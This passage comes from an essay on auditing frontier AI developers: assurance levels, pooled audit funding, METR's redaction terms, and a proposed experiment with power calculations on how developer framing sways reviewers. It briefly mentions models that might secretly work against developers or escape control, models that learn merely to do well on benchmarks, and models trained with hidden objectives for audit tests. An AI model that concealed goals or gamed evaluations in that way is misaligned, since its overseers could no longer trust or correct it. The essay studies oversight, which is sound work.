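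The four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues deal mainly with selective disclosure. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine more of the organisation. They also want auditors to define their own measures "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches", which would weaken the developer's framing. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, they propose standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A separate body would audit the auditors. Even with these safeguards, an auditor with excellent evidence could still be influenced by reading the company's conclusion first.

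A different proposal would keep the developer's framing at the centre. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims about AI models that might secretly work against them. This gives evaluators something definite to test and makes it harder for a company to rely on vague reassurance, but the developer still chooses which claims to make and which to leave out. Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this approach, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape control, and good benchmark results may only show that a model has learned to do well on benchmarks. Evaluators could combine the two approaches by writing their own list of claims that a safe developer should be able to make before they read the company's.

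Pooled funding is meant to keep developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors could work with the same developer only for a set period.

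The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for separating the choice and payment of auditors from the companies they audit, though the auditors there also knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum. Since the leading developers belong to the Forum, the fund's independence would depend heavily on who wrote its rules and appointed its managers. Rotating evaluators would break up friendships between them and company staff, but it would also remove the people who know where a particular company's weaknesses are. Only a handful of organisations can do this work, so a replacement might be worse or might not exist.

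The terms that METR published on 14 October 2026 concern the last stage, publication. They let METR tell readers whether redactions matter to its findings. In its November review of the automated research section, METR could say that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues also came out in October, but under older terms that let Anthropic veto it.

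This rule is valuable and takes little effort to follow. Readers can judge the argument as printed if they learn that no important evidence is missing, and they know to treat the conclusion as METR's opinion if most of it is. If every evaluator adopted the rule, a review without a statement about missing evidence would look suspicious. However, METR still decides what counts as important, and it noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. Charnock and colleagues would combine such a statement with their narrow right to redact, which would leave fewer redactions to report. Anthropic's White called the loss of verifiability a "trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

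| Safeguard | What it acts on | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Anchoring and one-sided reading of evidence | Missing evidence; who chose the evaluator |
| Disclosing ties | Readers' trust; sometimes the decision to accept a tie | The effect of a tie that remains |
| Sequential unmasking | Anchoring, the framing of conclusions, early contact with staff | Which tests the developer ran; hopes of future work |
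| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Contingent pay, retaliation, poor access | First impressions; the effects of closer contact |
| Higher assurance levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Selective disclosure; partly framing | Anchoring and personal sympathy |
| Pooled fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Allegiance to whoever chooses and pays | Dependence on access; framing |
| METR's October 2026 terms | Readers' ignorance of redactions | The missing evidence; everything before the draft |

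State laws that require audits mostly address the same things as the rules in the lower half of the table. None of those rules requires a reviewer to record a judgment before hearing the developer's, although such a requirement would need less money and legal authority than a fund or a new regulator.

### An experiment with two dossiers

Choosing between these safeguards would be easier if somebody had measured how much developers influence reviewers. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign qualified reviewers to read one of two dossiers on the same AI system. The developer would write one, and an independent team would write the other using the same facts but without the developer's conclusions, comparisons or emphasis. Half the readers of each dossier would also get an hour's briefing from the developer's staff.

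| | No developer briefing | Developer briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral dossier | Group A | Group B |
| Developer's dossier | Group C | Group D |

The difference between the top and bottom rows measures the effect of the developer's writing, and the difference between the columns measures the effect of the briefing. Each reviewer would estimate the chance of a serious incident in the form "1 in X", say whether the evidence supports a rating of "low", and list the facts that influenced them most. The list matters because Otzipka and Volbert's experiment suggests that people can give similar ratings while relying on different evidence.

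Keeping the facts equal is the hard part. A third team would have to check that every factual statement in one dossier also appears in the other. Staff at the briefing would probably mention something new, so the researchers should record it and give the other groups the same information in writing. Group B would then differ from Group A only in having heard the information from people who built the system.

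A "neutral" dossier also has a frame, because someone chose what goes on the first page. The researchers could add a version written by a critic of the company. If reviewers estimated a risk of 2% from the developer's version and 6% from the critic's, a fair presentation would probably produce an estimate in between, and the gap would show how much presentation can matter. De Quidt and colleagues used the same reasoning when they gave people hints in opposite directions.

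Developers might tone down a dossier if they knew it was for an experiment. Using a risk report that a company had already published on a retired model would avoid this, although reviewers might recognise it. The briefing is harder to arrange without the company's help. A developer that believes its contact with evaluators is harmless would have a good reason to take part, and former employees could give the briefing if no developer agreed.

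To learn whether the influence makes reviewers less accurate, researchers would also need a case with a known answer. They could train a small model to have a hidden flaw and see which reviewers miss it. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a secret objective. Three teams found the objective, and the one that failed had the least access. A new experiment would add someone trying to persuade the reviewers that the model is safe, which the 2025 exercise did not include.

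### How many reviewers it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. At those rates, a comparison of two equal groups needs roughly 16 ÷ *d*<sup>2</sup> people in each group, where *d* is the effect size.

| True effect size | People needed per group | Comparable result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 23 | The largest PCL-R difference in the forensic experiment |
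| 0.5 | 64 | Slightly below the smallest PCL-R difference |
| 0.3 | 175 | About the middle of the range for the Static-99R |

A "group" here means everyone who read the same dossier, with or without a briefing. The same 128 reviewers would therefore be enough to test both the dossier and the briefing for an effect of 0.5. Testing whether a briefing matters more to people who have read the developer's version would take four times as many reviewers, or 512, if the difference between the two briefing effects were also 0.5.

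There are probably not enough qualified reviewers for the larger versions. Most of the people who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter don't review risk reports professionally, and even if they all took part, they would not fill two groups of 64. A small study would be a mistake because it would either miss the influence or exaggerate it. With 23 people per group and a true effect of 0.3, the chance of detecting the effect is only about 17%, and a result would be significant only if the measured effect were at least 0.59, about twice the true one.

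A study could recruit people from related jobs, such as safety engineers, security testers and financial auditors. They would know less about AI, which might make them rely more on the developer, and they might care less about the answer. The largest allegiance effects came from professionals who thought the work was real, so a study of volunteers could underestimate the effect on reviewers whose careers are at stake.

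A better way is to give each reviewer several cases. One reviewer might read about one system in the developer's words and another in neutral words, while a second reviewer gets the opposite pairing. Comparing each reviewer's estimates with their own removes much of the variation between optimists and pessimists. If a reviewer's estimates are moderately correlated across cases (0.5), 34 people judging two cases each could detect an effect of 0.5, compared with 128 people judging one case each. For an effect of 0.3, 24 people judging eight cases each could replace 350 judging one.

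Those 24 reviewers would produce 192 judgments. If each judgment took two days at $1,000 a day, the reviewers would cost about $384,000, or around 4% of the smallest annual contribution that Koivula and Tlaie have in mind if companies paid every year. The calculation assumes that the developer influences all reviewers equally. If the influence varies, the study needs more of them, but having each person judge eight cases would also give some idea of how much reviewers differ. A one-off experiment can't measure those differences, and opposite reactions could cancel out in its average.

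A reviewer who reads four glowing dossiers and four dry ones may guess the study's purpose and start correcting for it. Researchers can vary the order, mix in other differences between the dossiers, leave long gaps between readings, and ask people at the end what they thought the study was testing. In 2006, Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron had five fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examine prints that each had declared a match about five years earlier, this time telling them that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their verdict. The study is tiny, but it compared each expert's verdicts on the same evidence, which is almost exactly what the definition of bias requires. A repeated AI review would be harder to disguise, because people remember a 100-page report better than a fingerprint.

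Researchers can give the same AI model the same case a thousand times because, unlike a human reviewer, it won't remember the earlier attempts. The results wouldn't show how people respond, but they would still be useful because evaluators already hand over part of their work to AI agents, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

Review organisations could also collect evidence from their ordinary work. On a panel of six, three randomly chosen reviewers could see the developer's conclusion at the start, while the other three could see it only after recording their own estimates. Each review would add three people to each group, so reaching 64 per group would take about 22 reviews if nobody served twice. A single organisation is unlikely to complete that many soon, but several could agree on the same procedure and pool their logs.
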